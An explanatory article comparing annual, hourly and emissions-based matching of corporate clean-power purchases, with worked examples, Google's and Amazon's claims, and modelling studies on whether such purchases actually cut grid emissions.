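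An outsider could estimate Amazon's total project by project, since the company publishes a list of projects with their locations. Climate TRACE, a coalition that tracks emissions independently, has done this for one Amazon solar farm in Rajasthan, India, and estimates that it avoids 280,000 tonnes a year. To do the same for the rest, an outsider would need each plant's actual output and opening date, and a marginal emissions rate for its grid. They could then compare the result with Amazon's 48 Mt, but to explain any difference they would also need the rate and baseline Amazon used for each project.

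## Annual, hourly and emissions matching compared

Companies that buy clean power disagree about what they should match. Under annual matching, a company buys as many clean megawatt-hours in a year as it uses. Under hourly matching, it counts clean power only against its use in the same hour, and normally only on the same grid. Under emissions matching, it buys clean power anywhere until its estimate of the emissions avoided equals its estimate of the emissions its demand causes. Each strategy has its own percentage:

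annual match = clean generation in the year ÷ electricity used in the year

hourly match = the smaller of clean generation and use in each hour, added up over the year ÷ electricity used in the year

emissions match = estimated emissions avoided ÷ estimated emissions caused

### One day under the three rules

Suppose a data centre draws 100 MW around the clock, or 2,400 MWh a day. Its owner has a contract with a solar farm on the same grid. The farm produces 300 MW for eight hours a day, which is also 2,400 MWh. If every day is the same, the annual match is 100%.

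The hourly match is 33%, because the farm covers all 800 MWh that the data centre uses in the eight sunny hours and nothing in the other 16. The farm's surplus of 1,600 MWh goes to other users, and the company gets no credit for it.

For the effect on emissions, assume a marginal rate of 0.2 tonnes per MWh in the sunny hours, when the grid already has plenty of solar power, and 0.5 in the rest:

| | Electricity | Marginal rate | Change in emissions |
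|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre, sunny hours | 800 MWh | 0.2 | +160 t |
| Data centre, other hours | 1,600 MWh | 0.5 | +800 t |
| Solar farm | 2,400 MWh | 0.2 | −480 t |
| Net | | | +480 t |

The emissions match is therefore 50%, and a company that could advertise 100% renewable electricity has added 480 tonnes a day. The hourly match understates the benefit of the solar purchase, because it shows 1,600 MWh as uncovered, which cause 800 tonnes, but excludes the 320 tonnes that the surplus solar power avoids.

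All this assumes that nobody would have built the farm without the contract. If only half of its output is additional, it avoids 240 tonnes and the net change is +720. In general:

net change = Σ (use × marginal rate) − a × Σ (clean generation × marginal rate where the plant is)

The sums run over every hour, and *a* is the additional share of the clean generation, from 0 to 1. Both sums need the same type of marginal rate. If it is a long-run rate, it already accounts for other projects that the new plant displaces, so *a* should reflect only whether the contracted plant would exist without the buyer. Otherwise the company would deduct the same displacement twice.

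The result depends on where the solar farm is. On a grid with a marginal rate of 0.8, 1,200 MWh of additional solar power, half of what the data centre uses, would avoid 960 tonnes and offset the data centre's entire effect on emissions. On the data centre's own grid, the same offset would take 4,800 MWh, and probably more, because that much extra solar power would push the midday rate below 0.2.

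| Purchase, all of it additional | Annual match | Hourly match | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 MWh of solar, same grid | 100% | 33% | +480 t |
| 4,800 MWh of solar, same grid | 200% | 33% | 0 t |
| 1,200 MWh of solar, grid at 0.8 | 50% | 0% | 0 t |
| 100 MW geothermal plant running all day, same grid | 100% | 100% | 0 t |

### Google's hourly score

Google is the best-known user of hourly matching, and Google's *24/7 Carbon-Free Energy* (2021) sets out its method. For each hour and each regional grid, Google counts the output of its contracted carbon-free plants, up to the amount its data centres use. It ignores anything above that. It then assumes that the rest of its electricity has the same carbon-free share as the local grid, including imports:

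score = (contracted carbon-free power, capped at use + grid's carbon-free share × remaining use) ÷ total use

Suppose the grid in the example is 60% carbon-free in the sunny hours and 30% in the others. The contract covers 800 MWh and the grid supplies another 480 MWh of carbon-free power at night, so the score is 53% instead of the strict 33%. Doubling the solar farm would not raise the score. Without any contract, the data centre would still score 40%.

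The grid term makes the score a reasonable description of the power around a data centre, but it credits Google with clean power from plants that other people paid for. It can also count power that other customers have claimed, which is the problem Maji and colleagues found in published grid averages. If other buyers held certificates for half of the clean power at night, only 15 of every 85 remaining megawatt-hours would be clean, and the score in the example would drop from 53% to 45%.

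Google's *2023 Environmental Report* (2023) lists each grid's carbon-free share next to Google's score, so readers can see what its contracts contributed in 2022. In New South Wales both figures were 27%, and in Victoria both were 34%, so the contracts added nothing to its score there. In the Netherlands the grid was 42% carbon-free and Google scored 57%.

Across all its data centres, Google's hourly matching score was 61% in 2019 and 67% in 2020. S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) gives 66% for 2024 and 65% for 2025. The data centres used 38% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. By a rough calculation, the electricity not matched with carbon-free power in the same hour grew from 10.4 to 14.8 TWh, an increase of more than 40%.

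The score also varies widely by place. Google's data centre in Mesa, Arizona, runs on 86% clean electricity, according to Axios, while the average for Asia-Pacific is 13%. S&P Global attributes the low figure to a shortage of land for wind and solar farms in Singapore, Taiwan and Japan.

The schedule that Ernst & Young reviewed gives a third percentage, between the hourly score and the headline claim of 100%. It allocates renewable electricity to the regions where Google used power:

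| Region, 2025 | Electricity used | Renewable electricity allocated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 32.2 TWh | 29.0 TWh | 90% |
| Europe, Middle East, Africa | 6.3 TWh | 6.0 TWh | 95% |
| Latin America | 0.6 TWh | 0.5 TWh | 82% |
| Asia-Pacific | 4.5 TWh | 0.7 TWh | 15% |
| World | 43.6 TWh | 36.2 TWh | 83% |

Google reaches 100% on an annual basis by counting 10.6 TWh of renewable power already on the grids, about a quarter of its electricity use, and by letting surplus purchases in one region count toward its use in another. Counting purchases only within their own region gives 83%, and matching them by hour and local grid gives 65%.

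In Asia-Pacific, the regional and hourly figures are almost the same because Google has bought so little clean power there that timing hardly matters. Outside Asia-Pacific, its purchases equal 91% of its annual use, but the hourly score works out to about 71%. The 20-point gap comes from hours and local grids where Google's clean power fell short. It would be wider if the hourly score did not also count nuclear plants and the clean share of the grid.

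### Granular certificates and deliverability

A company that reports an hourly match needs evidence of when each plant generated electricity. Ordinary energy attribute certificates usually show the month or year of generation, but granular certificates show the hour, so a buyer can pay for a wind farm's output at 2 a.m. on a particular night. Google Cloud describes an early trial of granular certificates in the Midwest with M-RETS, a certificate registry. In Denmark, the solar developer Better Energy tested them with Google until the end of 2024, using hourly readings from smart meters at both companies.

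Hourly records matter most for storage. Google Cloud writes that with ordinary certificates, "we can't ensure that new batteries on grids are charged with carbon-free energy". If a battery takes in 100 MWh of solar power at noon and returns 85 MWh at 9 p.m., a registry can cancel 100 noon certificates and issue 85 for 9 p.m., which records both the change of hour and the energy lost.

Certificates for different hours can also have different prices. On a grid with a lot of solar power, a noon certificate may be worth almost nothing while a midnight one is scarce, which rewards developers who build batteries, geothermal plants or wind farms in windy places. The market is still small. Google's Kate Brandt told Trellis that the certificates would "take some time" to reach scale, and the company was still expanding their use in November 2026 (Stauffer, 2026, *A smarter way to track and buy clean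 energy*).

Hourly matching normally comes with a deliverability rule, which requires clean power to come from a grid area from which it could plausibly reach the user. Nobody can trace the power itself, so the rule is based on the connections between grids. Under the version that the GHG Protocol has proposed for Scope 2 reports, generators would need an electrical link to the buyer, according to OneStop ESG.

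Current rules are much looser. The Emissions First Partnership, a coalition that favours emissions matching, gives the example of a business in Wyoming that signs a clean power contract in Texas and reports zero emissions. A deliverability rule would exclude the Texan power because most of Texas has its own grid, with only small links to the rest of the country. The partnership would count it, but at the Texas grid's emission rate.

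Deliverability makes the claim that a data centre runs on clean power more credible, but it does not necessarily cut more emissions. The solar farm on the grid at 0.8 fails the deliverability test, yet each megawatt-hour it generates avoids four times as much emissions as one from the local farm. The best climate argument for the rule is indirect. The rule stops buyers from concentrating in the few places with the cheapest wind and sun, where new plants increasingly compete with other clean plants, and makes them buy clean power on the grids that their own data centres burden.

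The test is also rough because a grid region can span several states and its power lines can fill up. A solar farm behind a full line may have to waste its extra output, even though on paper it could deliver to every data centre in the region.

### An hourly certificate from an old plant

Suppose the data centre's owner replaces the solar contract with 100 granular certificates for every hour of the day, bought from an 80-year-old dam on the same grid. The annual and hourly matches are both 100%, and the power is deliverable. If the dam would have run anyway, *a* is zero and the net change is +960 tonnes, the same as if the company had bought nothing.

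Emissions matching also fails here if the company ignores additionality. Multiplying the dam's output by the marginal rates gives 960 tonnes "avoided" and a net effect of zero.

Supporters of hourly matching can answer that certificates for hours with little clean power will run out sooner than annual ones. Suppose old dams supply 500 MW on a grid at night and no other clean plant runs then. If hourly buyers want 300 MW, 200 MW of night certificates go unsold and the price stays close to zero. If they want 600 MW, they are 100 MW short and the price rises, which may make a battery or a wind farm worth building. Under annual matching, buyers would have covered the shortfall with cheap noon certificates, without anyone needing to build anything.

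Hourly matching can shrink the surplus of cheap certificates, but only once buyers want more certificates for a given hour than existing plants supply. On grids with large dams or many reactors, it may take a lot of buyers to exceed that supply.

Google has a 20-year contract for 670 MW from two hydroelectric plants in Pennsylvania, Holtwood and Safe Harbor, which have both run since before the Second World War. At 40% of that capacity, they would generate about 2.3 TWh a year, around 5% of Google's 2025 electricity use. Google has also contracted for 615 MW from Duane Arnold, a closed nuclear plant in Iowa that is due to restart in 2029. Both purchases can raise Google's hourly matching score on the plants' grids, but the case that the purchased power is additional is much stronger for Duane Arnold, as it is for Microsoft's Crane reactor.

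### The case for buying around the clock

Google published its method to help other companies "maximize their impact on grid decarbonization". The Climate Group, a charity that runs a coalition of hourly buyers, makes a similar case in its *24/7 Frequently Asked Questions*, which lists a "diverse mix of clean energy technologies", more storage and less reliance on fossil power among the benefits. A company that has to cover its electricity use on a windless night must pay for something that can supply power then, which more solar panels cannot do. Grids will need a great deal of this kind of supply before they can close their last gas plants.

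Hourly matching can also reduce a buyer's reliance on estimates of marginal emissions. If additional plants on the same grid generate exactly what the data centre uses in every hour, the two sums in the net-change formula cancel whatever the marginal rates are. The geothermal plant in the example brings the net change to zero at marginal rates of 0.2 and 0.5 tonnes, and would do the same at 0.4 and 0.9. The solar farm on the distant grid does so only if the marginal rate there is 0.8. At 0.6, it would avoid 720 tonnes, leaving a net increase of 240 tonnes. A buyer who distrusts these estimates therefore has good reason to match by the hour, provided that the plants are new and the match is nearly complete.

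Google's score of 65% means it is only partly matched, and for such a buyer, where it spends the next dollar matters more. An additional 100 MWh at night on the data centre's grid avoids 50 tonnes. The same amount on the grid with a rate of 0.8 tonnes per MWh avoids 80 tonnes, and daytime solar power there may well cost less than stored power at night. A company that insists on raising its local score may therefore spend more money and avoid fewer emissions.

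The usual reply is that early customers for technologies that supply power at night make them cheaper for everyone, as early buyers did for solar panels. Google's work with the geothermal company Fervo fits that account. Google agreed in 2021 to finance a pilot plant in Nevada, which began running in 2023, and then arranged to buy 115 MW from a larger Fervo project through the local utility. In December 2025 it joined Fervo's $462 million funding round, mainly for a 500 MW project in Utah.

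This is a good argument for funding new technology, but a company can do that without an hourly target. Amazon follows an "emissions-first approach" and has put $500 million into X-energy, which designs small reactors. Amazon aims to bring more than five gigawatts of new nuclear capacity online by 2039. An hourly target does, however, give a company an ongoing reason to buy such power, and it lets outsiders see when the company falls behind.

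### The case for buying where emissions fall most

The Emissions First Partnership wants companies to count tonnes of emissions instead of megawatt-hours. In a 2023 opinion article for Utility Dive, staff from four member companies wrote that solar power displaces almost four times as much carbon in West Virginia, which burns mostly coal for electricity, as in California. A 50 MW solar farm in West Virginia would therefore displace nearly twice as much carbon as a 100 MW farm in California, but the Californian contract would add twice as much to a company's renewable energy total.

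The argument is strong when the contracts are equally additional. It may be even stronger where few developers have built solar farms, because a corporate contract there is more likely to determine whether a project gets built.

Amazon says its projects in India could avoid 55 times more carbon each year than the same capacity in Sweden. Even if Indian projects avoid 0.9 tonnes per MWh and generate twice as much per megawatt as Swedish ones, that ratio implies that a Swedish megawatt-hour avoids only about 0.03 tonnes. This seems too low. Sweden gets little power from fossil fuels, but it exports electricity to neighbours that burn coal and gas, and extra Swedish wind power can displace some of their fossil generation. Building in India probably still avoids more carbon, but by a factor smaller than 55.

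In its proposal to the GHG Protocol, the partnership would make this approach the basis of Scope 2 reporting:

induced emissions − avoided emissions = Scope 2 emissions

The formula resembles the net-change formula but omits *a*. The proposal leaves the quality of purchases to separate criteria, so a qualifying project counts in full even if half its output would have existed anyway. It also accepts unbundled certificates from unknown plants as lower-grade data.

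The proposal would also allow a mismatch in emission rates. Companies with hourly data would use marginal rates for both their demand and their projects, but those with only annual data could use a grid average for their demand and a marginal rate for their projects. With American figures of about 0.4 tonnes per MWh for the average and 0.59 for the short-run marginal rate, a company that used 100 MWh would count 40 tonnes of emissions, and 68 MWh of solar power would be enough for it to report zero. The proposal would at least require companies to disclose which type of rate they used, so readers could spot the mismatch.

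Subtracting avoided emissions also means that an inventory is no longer a share of the emissions power plants released. If the data centre's owner bought 2,400 MWh on the grid where each MWh avoids 0.8 tonnes, it would report 960 − 1,920, or minus 960 tonnes. Reporting avoided emissions in a separate statement would solve this. By May 2026 the partnership was welcoming the GHG Protocol's work on "impact accounting and multi-statement disclosures" in a letter published by GHG Protocol (2026).

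Critics' more basic objection is that the avoided emissions may not be real. A Princeton study modelled corporate buying and found that strategies other than hourly matching had almost no long-run effect, because developers in the model would have built the same cheap wind and solar farms anyway. The Utility Dive article replies, as O'Shaughnessy does, that few projects open without a long contract. It could draw on the experience of the partnership's members, who had by then signed contracts for more than 35 gigawatts.

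That answer leaves open whether another buyer was waiting, and it does not justify the unbundled certificates that the partnership's proposal would accept. But the Princeton result relied on generous federal tax credits, and their phase-out strengthens the partnership's case.

When both sides accept that a plant is additional, they differ only on how to count surplus power. The partnership's proposal shows that its formula still works for a company that buys only on its own grid and matches by the hour. In the worked day, the partnership would credit the company with 320 tonnes for the solar power it did not use, while Google's score would give it no credit for that power.

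### Who belongs to each camp

EPRI grouped Google and Microsoft with the buyers that pursue hourly matching, and Amazon and Meta with those that pursue the largest cut in emissions. But Microsoft's claim to have matched 100% of its electricity in fiscal 2025 was based on annual matching, as was Amazon's claim for calendar 2025. Amazon says it directs investments to "the grids that need them most", but it has not published its total electricity use, so outsiders cannot calculate its emissions match.

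Supporters of hourly matching gained a formal group on 23 June 2026, when the Climate Group launched its 24/7 Carbon Free Coalition. BusinessGreen's *Climate Group launches 24/7 Carbon Free Coalition* (2026) lists Google, Unilever and the drug company AstraZeneca among the members, which promised to measure and report their hourly matched electricity in at least one market. A company can keep that promise even if it matches only 20% of its electricity hour by hour, so membership commits it more to disclosure than to round-the-clock clean power.

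Amazon, General Motors, Intel, Meta and the electric vehicle maker Rivian founded the Emissions First Partnership in 2022. It had ten members in 2023, including Akamai, Heineken and Salesforce. In its May 2026 letter, it counted 32 organisations, which together had bought more than 50 gigawatts of clean energy since 2008. These organisations include project developers and non-profit groups as well as buyers. Developers sell clean power, so they have a direct financial interest in rules that let customers buy it anywhere.

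A larger group has objected to compulsory hourly matching. In April 2026 more than 60 companies asked the GHG Protocol to make some of its stricter Scope 2 proposals optional, according to Insurance Journal's *Apple, Amazon Push Back on Stricter Emissions Reporting Rules* (2026). A list of signatories from GEPR (2026), a Japanese energy policy site, includes at least four of the partnership's ten 2023 members: Akamai, Amazon, General Motors and Salesforce. It also includes Apple, FedEx and the oat-milk maker Oatly. Companies that signed the request don't necessarily support the partnership's alternative.

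## What models find about each way of buying

Nobody can rerun a decade of power plant construction without the corporate buyers, so researchers simulate it with capacity-expansion models, the same kind that produces long-run marginal rates. Given costs, weather, hourly demand and the law, the model works out the cheapest set of plants, batteries and power lines to build, run and close. To test a way of buying, researchers run the model once without corporate buyers and once with the extra condition that some customers must match their use with clean power. Nothing else changes, so the difference in emissions is the effect of the purchases:

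effect per MWh = (emissions without the purchases − emissions with them) ÷ electricity the buyers use

Testing additionality requires an estimate of what would have happened without the purchase, and these studies use models to make it. They disagree about annual matching, mostly because they make different assumptions about what other developers do when a company buys clean energy.

### How a purchase can leave the grid unchanged

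Suppose solar power in a region costs $30 per MWh after tax credits. The first farms would earn $50 per MWh, but solar farms all generate at the same time of day, so each extra TWh a year lowers every farm's earnings by $1 per MWh. Developers keep building until earnings fall to $30 per MWh, at 20 TWh a year.

Now companies sign contracts for 5 TWh of new solar under annual matching. If other developers still built 20 TWh, the total would be 25 TWh and solar would earn only $25, less than it costs. So the other developers stop at 15 TWh. The region ends up with the same 20 TWh of solar and burns the same amount of gas. The companies pay nothing extra, because power sales cover the full cost of their farms.

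The companies' purchases add solar if they want more than the market would build. If they contract for 25 TWh, other developers build nothing and the region gains 5 TWh, but the companies have to cover a gap of $5 on every megawatt-hour. Their purchases also add solar if a law requires utilities to buy 30 TWh of it for their own customers. The utilities cannot count the companies' farms toward that requirement, so a purchase of 5 TWh brings the total to 35 TWh.

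Under hourly matching, the companies also need clean power at night. If gas is the cheapest supply at night, nobody else would have built a geothermal plant or a large battery for those hours, so the companies' plants displace much less clean power.

### Princeton: almost nothing from annual matching

The most influential study, *System-level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-free Electricity Procurement Strategies* by Xu, Ricks and colleagues, compares annual, hourly and emissions matching on the western US grid in 2030. It was released as a Princeton working paper in September 2023 and published in *Joule* in 2024. In the main cases, 10% or 25% of commercial and industrial demand takes part, either in California or in Wyoming and Colorado. In California, 25% is about 48 TWh a year, slightly more than Google used worldwide in 2025. Every purchase has to come from a new plant in the buyers' own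 region, so certificates from old dams do not count.

As a benchmark, the researchers also removed the buyers' demand from the modeled grid and measured how far emissions fell. A strategy that cuts emissions by the same amount cancels out the emissions caused by the buyers' demand.

| Per MWh the buyers use | California | Wyoming and Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: emissions that disappear with the demand | About 0.25 t | More than 0.4 t |
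| Cut from annual matching | 0 to 0.02 t | About zero |
| Cut from emissions matching | 0 to 0.04 t | About zero |
| Cut from 100% hourly matching | More than 0.25 t | From 0.2 t up to the benchmark |
| Extra cost of 84% hourly matching | $8 | About $1 |
| Extra cost of 100% hourly matching | Up to $27 | $6 to $15 |

The upper figures for annual and emissions matching in California are rough calculations from the extra costs and costs per tonne that the study gives for 25% participation.

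Annual buyers in the model bought the cheapest clean power, mostly solar in California and wind in Wyoming and Colorado. Other developers then built less solar and wind. Federal tax credits, worth $26 per MWh or 30% of construction costs, already made many of those projects profitable without a corporate contract.

Emissions matching failed for the same reason. The short-run marginal plant in California often burns fossil fuel, even at midday. The accounting therefore credits a new solar farm with displacing gas, even though in the long run it displaces another solar farm that would otherwise have been built.

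But buyers in the Princeton test had to stay in their own region, so it left out buying where the cuts are largest, which is what supporters of emissions matching, such as the non-profit WattTime (2025), most want to do. A purchase on a distant grid where few others are building could cut emissions more.

Choosing that grid is difficult, however. EPRI's *System Impacts of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement and "Emissionality" Strategies* reports that the regions with the highest emissions today do not necessarily offer the largest cuts. The ranking of regions also depends on whether the emission rate used is a historical average, short-run or long-run rate, so a buyer who relies on the wrong one could choose a region where its purchase cuts emissions less.

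Hourly matching cut emissions in both regions but raised buyers' costs. In California, it added $27 per MWh to a modelled wholesale cost of $33.90, an increase of 80%. For a data centre drawing a steady 100 MW, that would be about $24 million a year, compared with $5 million to $13 million in Wyoming and Colorado, where wind is cheap. The extra cost was roughly a fifth lower when buyers in the model could use long-duration storage, advanced geothermal plants and gas plants with carbon capture. The real cost is probably higher, because the modelled buyers have perfect knowledge of future weather and can pool their purchases.

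The emissions cuts from hourly matching also depend on a limit on surplus power that buyers might not observe. In the main cases, a buyer aiming for 100% could contract for a surplus of at most 20% of its use. When Xu and colleagues removed the limit in Wyoming and Colorado, the buyers at 10% participation contracted for more than five times the electricity they used, nearly all of it from wind. That many wind farms usually produce enough power for the buyers even in calm hours, and the buyers sell the rest. The farms mostly replaced wind farms that others would have built, and the cut in emissions almost disappeared. A high hourly score is therefore much better evidence if the company also discloses how much surplus power it bought.

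Annual matching had almost no effect on emissions without a binding clean energy law, but with one it became the cheapest way to avoid a tonne. The researchers added a rule requiring 80% clean electricity across the western grid, up from 74% in the model's reference case. Annual matching then cut emissions by more than the benchmark in California, though by less in Wyoming and Colorado, at a cost of $1 to $3 per MWh. Each tonne avoided cost $10 to $40, compared with $20 to $100 under hourly matching.

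Ricks told Latitude Media that the main result should hold wherever clean power that pays for itself grows faster than corporate demand for it. O'Shaughnessy's objection, in his report for EPA, applies fully here, because the model assumes that every profitable project gets built, while real developers often fail to build them. The near-zero figure is therefore best read as applying to a market where projects that lose a corporate buyer readily find other revenue.

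### Berlin: annual matching works if national targets hold

Riepin and Brown (2023) found a more favourable result for annual matching in their study of round-the-clock clean power. They modelled the European grid in 2025 and 2030, with buyers in Ireland, western Denmark, Germany or Poland. In each case, the buyers made up 10% of commercial and industrial demand and had to buy power from new plants in the same zone. Riepin and Brown did not test emissions matching.

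In the modelling for Germany in 2025, annual matching cut power emissions by 11.1 Mt a year and full hourly matching cut them by up to 14 Mt. The buyers used a steady 3.8 gigawatts, so annual matching cut about 0.33 tonnes for each megawatt-hour they used, and hourly matching up to about 0.42 tonnes. For Ireland in 2030, annual matching cut 0.2 Mt and hourly matching up to 0.4 Mt.

Annual matching works here because every country has to meet its national renewable target without counting the buyers' plants. Other developers cannot cut back below the target, as in the solar example with a 30 TWh law. This assumption is generous to annual matching, because a real national target usually counts every wind farm, whoever buys its power. A government on course to meet its target could therefore respond to corporate purchases by supporting fewer farms.

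The results also depend on how the model treats Europe's carbon market. The European Union issues a limited number of emission allowances, so when German plants burn less coal, other companies may use the allowances those plants no longer need. Riepin and Brown leave this effect out by setting a fixed carbon price of €80 per tonne in 2025 and €130 in 2030. They also report emissions only inside the buyer's zone, so their figures exclude changes in emissions across the border.

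Their comparison of partial scores is useful for judging Google because they used Google's formula, which counts the clean share of the grid. In Ireland in 2025, buyers with no clean energy contracts scored 54%, and annual matching raised that to 83%. Hourly matching cut emissions more than annual matching only when the hourly target was above about 85%. Google's score for 2025 was 65%. In this model, a buyer that aimed only for an hourly score of 65% would have cut emissions less than one that bought enough new local wind and solar to match its annual use.

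The cost of hourly matching rises steeply as the score nears 100%. Scores of 90% to 95% cost the Irish buyers little more than annual matching, while 98% cost 54% more, and going from 98% to 100% more than doubled the cost. The buyers needed 1.3 gigawatts of wind and solar to match a steady load of 220 megawatts over the year, and 4.0 gigawatts plus batteries to match it every hour. When they could also use hydrogen storage and plants that capture their carbon dioxide, a full hourly match cost only 15% more than annual matching. Those technologies are mostly still prototypes, and Riepin and Brown had to assume some of their costs.

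Hourly matching reduced emissions in two ways that an earlier Princeton report, *System-level Impacts of 24/7 Carbon-free Electricity Procurement*, had identified. The buyers' plants covered hours when the grid would otherwise have burned gas, and the buyers sold surplus clean power to everyone else. Riepin and Brown reran the model without surplus sales to separate the two effects. The better match with demand accounted for a major share of the emissions cut in every country.

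The same purchase avoided far more emissions on a dirty grid. Full hourly matching avoided 572 kilograms of carbon dioxide per MWh in Poland in 2025, but less than 4 kilograms in Denmark in 2030, where hardly any fossil power was left to displace. This supports the Emissions First Partnership's point about location, although the study was designed to test a different strategy.

### E3: an advantage that fades

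E3's *Consequential Impacts of Voluntary Clean Energy Procurement* (2024) is the main challenge to the case for hourly matching. E3, an energy consultancy in San Francisco, used the model that California's regulator uses for planning. In its scenario, buyers representing a quarter of commercial and industrial demand on the state's main grid matched all their electricity use, which came to 36.7 TWh in 2030. E3 modeled the grid to 2045 in five-year steps, while the Princeton team looked only at 2030.

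It ran the model with California's clean energy law, which requires 100% clean electricity by 2045, and again without any state clean energy policy. It also modelled two kinds of hourly buyer, one that sells its surplus to the grid and one that cannot trade with the grid.

| Cut in emissions, Mt a year | State law, 2030 | State law, 2035 | No state law, 2030 | No state law, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
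| Annual matching | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Hourly matching, surplus sold | 1.9 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 0.2 |
| Hourly matching, no trading | 2.6 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 |

With the law in place, annual matching did as well as hourly matching with surplus sales. The hourly buyers built more, but utilities counted the surplus towards their legal requirement and built 8.7 TWh less themselves in 2030.

Without the law, hourly matching cut emissions three times as much as annual matching in 2030. By 2035 nearly all of that reduction had disappeared, because developers would by then have built as much clean power without the companies. E3 argues that the Princeton result describes a single point in time with a sudden jump in demand, and that real buyers would arrive gradually and have less effect. But the effect lasted longer in E3's model when buyers representing half of commercial and industrial demand took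 part.

That is a sound criticism of any claim that hourly matching changes the grid permanently. But carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time, so emissions avoided for a few years still matter. In E3's own results without the state law, hourly matching with surplus sales avoids 38.0 Mt from 2025 to 2064, and annual matching avoids 11.7 Mt. Hourly matching costs $18 per tonne avoided and annual matching costs $2, both low compared with the Princeton estimates.

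E3 expects real hourly buyers to face costs closer to those of the buyer that cannot trade, about $270 to $330 per tonne, because certificates for 8,760 separate hours would be hard to sell. That is a reasonable concern about certificates, but a wind farm can sell its surplus electricity on the wholesale market even if nobody wants them. The low-cost case without the state law does not depend on certificate sales either, since E3 assumes in that case that nobody else wants the certificates.

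E3's summary also overstates how much clean energy hourly buyers must purchase. It says that without the state law they need 300% to 400% of their demand, but E3's tables imply about 52 TWh in 2030 for buyers that sell their surplus, or 140% of their use. The 400% figure applies to the hours with the largest surplus.

E3's warning about weather is stronger. E3 took the plants its model had chosen to match demand in every hour and simulated them with the weather of 2015, a poor year for wind and sun. They fell short in about 5% of hours, and in the difficult hours around 30% of demand could go unmatched. A company that promises 100% hourly matching would have to pay for more plants, buy certificates from others or miss its target in bad years.

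Higher costs could also drive buyers away. E3 uses earlier research on demand for certificates to estimate that doubling their price from $3.68 to $7.36 would cut US voluntary purchases by 10% to 50%, and that a 50% fall would raise emissions by 68 Mt. The 68 Mt figure assumes that every lost purchase would have avoided half a tonne of emissions per MWh. Losing buyers could raise emissions where annual purchases lead to new plants, but it would do little harm in E3's own case without the state law, where annual purchases avoid no emissions by 2035.

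### When the buyer is a new customer

The main cases in these three studies compare an existing customer that buys clean power with the same customer buying ordinary power. A new data centre's purchases must first make up for the emissions its own demand causes. The Princeton benchmark can be used to make a rough estimate of the net effect. In California, new demand would add about 0.25 tonnes per MWh. Annual matching would offset almost none of that, while a full hourly match would more than offset it. In Wyoming and Colorado, new demand would add over 0.4 tonnes per MWh, and a full hourly match might offset only about half.

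Studies of hydrogen model new electricity demand directly. Electrolysers use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and governments had to decide which clean power purchases would qualify their owners for subsidies. Ricks, Xu and Jenkins (2023), in *Minimizing emissions from grid-based hydrogen production in the United States*, found that looser rules could leave this hydrogen dirtier than hydrogen made from natural gas. Hourly matching with new, deliverable clean power led to much lower emissions. According to Xu and colleagues, the hydrogen studies also showed that limited power lines between the power plant and the user can weaken the benefit, and that buyers can use up the best clean sites and leave other customers with fossil power.

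*Temporal regulation of renewable supply for electrolytic hydrogen* (Zeyen, Riepin and Brown, 2024) found that annual matching raised emissions in Europe when electrolysers ran constantly, even though the wind and solar farms were new and local. This is consistent with the cuts that Riepin and Brown found for existing customers. The new farms displace some fossil power in both cases, but constant new demand also needs power on windless nights. A new data centre is more like those electrolysers than like an existing customer, so the German cut of 0.33 tonnes per MWh does not show that annual matching cancels its emissions. If its demand added 0.5 tonnes per MWh, 0.17 tonnes would remain.

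*The influence of additionality and time-matching requirements on the emissions from grid-connected hydrogen production* (Giovanniello et al., 2024) explains much of the disagreement between models. It compares two versions of additionality in Texas and Florida. In the first, the hydrogen producer's wind and solar farms compete with other clean plants, as in the solar example, where the companies' 5 TWh made other developers stop at 15 TWh. In the second, the model fixes what everybody else builds and adds the producer's farms on top, so the region in the solar example would have 25 TWh. Annual matching led to high emissions in the first version and low emissions in the second, while hourly matching kept emissions low in both.

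Which of the two versions to use is a judgement about the particular market. Competition is the better assumption where wind and solar are profitable on their own and developers have years to adjust. The buyer's plants add to what others build where a binding law sets the total, or where the buyer pays for something nobody else would build.

### After the tax credits

Newer work from EPRI, which power companies largely fund, finds that annual matching cuts emissions more than Princeton found, but still much less than hourly matching. EPRI's *System Effects of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement* finds that annual matching achieves 13% to 38% of the emission cuts from hourly matching. *System Effects of Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement* (Bistline, Blanford and colleagues, 2025) models a range of policies, rules and technologies across US regions. It estimates the extra cost of clean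 power at $11 to $63 per MWh nationally and $1 to $130 in individual regions, a wider range than in earlier studies. At the national estimates, a buyer with no clean power to start with would pay about $350 million to $2 billion extra a year to cover 32.2 TWh, the amount Google used in North America in 2025.

Bistline and colleagues also find that policy has a strong influence on what purchases achieve, and that stricter emissions policies or larger subsidies can leave less for buyers to add. That matters because the Princeton and E3 studies assumed generous federal tax credits, which are now ending for new wind and solar. The solar example shows why losing the credits might rescue annual matching in some places and not others. Suppose the cost rises from $30 to $40 per MWh, and companies again sign contracts for 5 TWh:

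| Tax credits | Solar that utilities must buy by law | Built without the companies | Built with the companies | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 12 TWh | 20 TWh | 20 TWh | 0 |
| No | 12 TWh | 12 TWh | 17 TWh | 5 TWh |
| No | None | 10 TWh | 10 TWh | 0 |

With the credits, developers build more than the law requires, so the law has no effect. Without them, the market alone would build only 10 TWh, so the law determines how much is built, and the companies' purchases add to that amount. Where there is no such law, developers build less without the credits, but a corporate purchase still displaces another project as long as some solar pays for itself.

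In the model of the western grid, renewable supply was not far above what state laws required. ESIG's *System-Level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement Strategies* (2023), a set of answers from a webinar on the Princeton study, reports that the laws required renewables other than hydropower equal to about 34% of demand, while supply in the model was 43%. Supply would have to fall by roughly a fifth before those laws determined how much gets built. Losing a credit of $26 per MWh could plausibly cause that fall, but the researchers had not explored this in depth.

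Data centre growth has a similar effect, because state requirements for renewable power are usually a percentage of electricity sales. If western demand rose by about a quarter and the supply of renewable power stayed the same, the amount required would rise to match that supply. In practice, higher demand would also raise prices and lead developers to build more renewable power, so the gap between the two would close more slowly.

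Annual purchases in states with firm requirements therefore probably achieve more now than the Princeton study implies. But companies have bought the most in Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas, where conditions are closer to those in the last row of the table.

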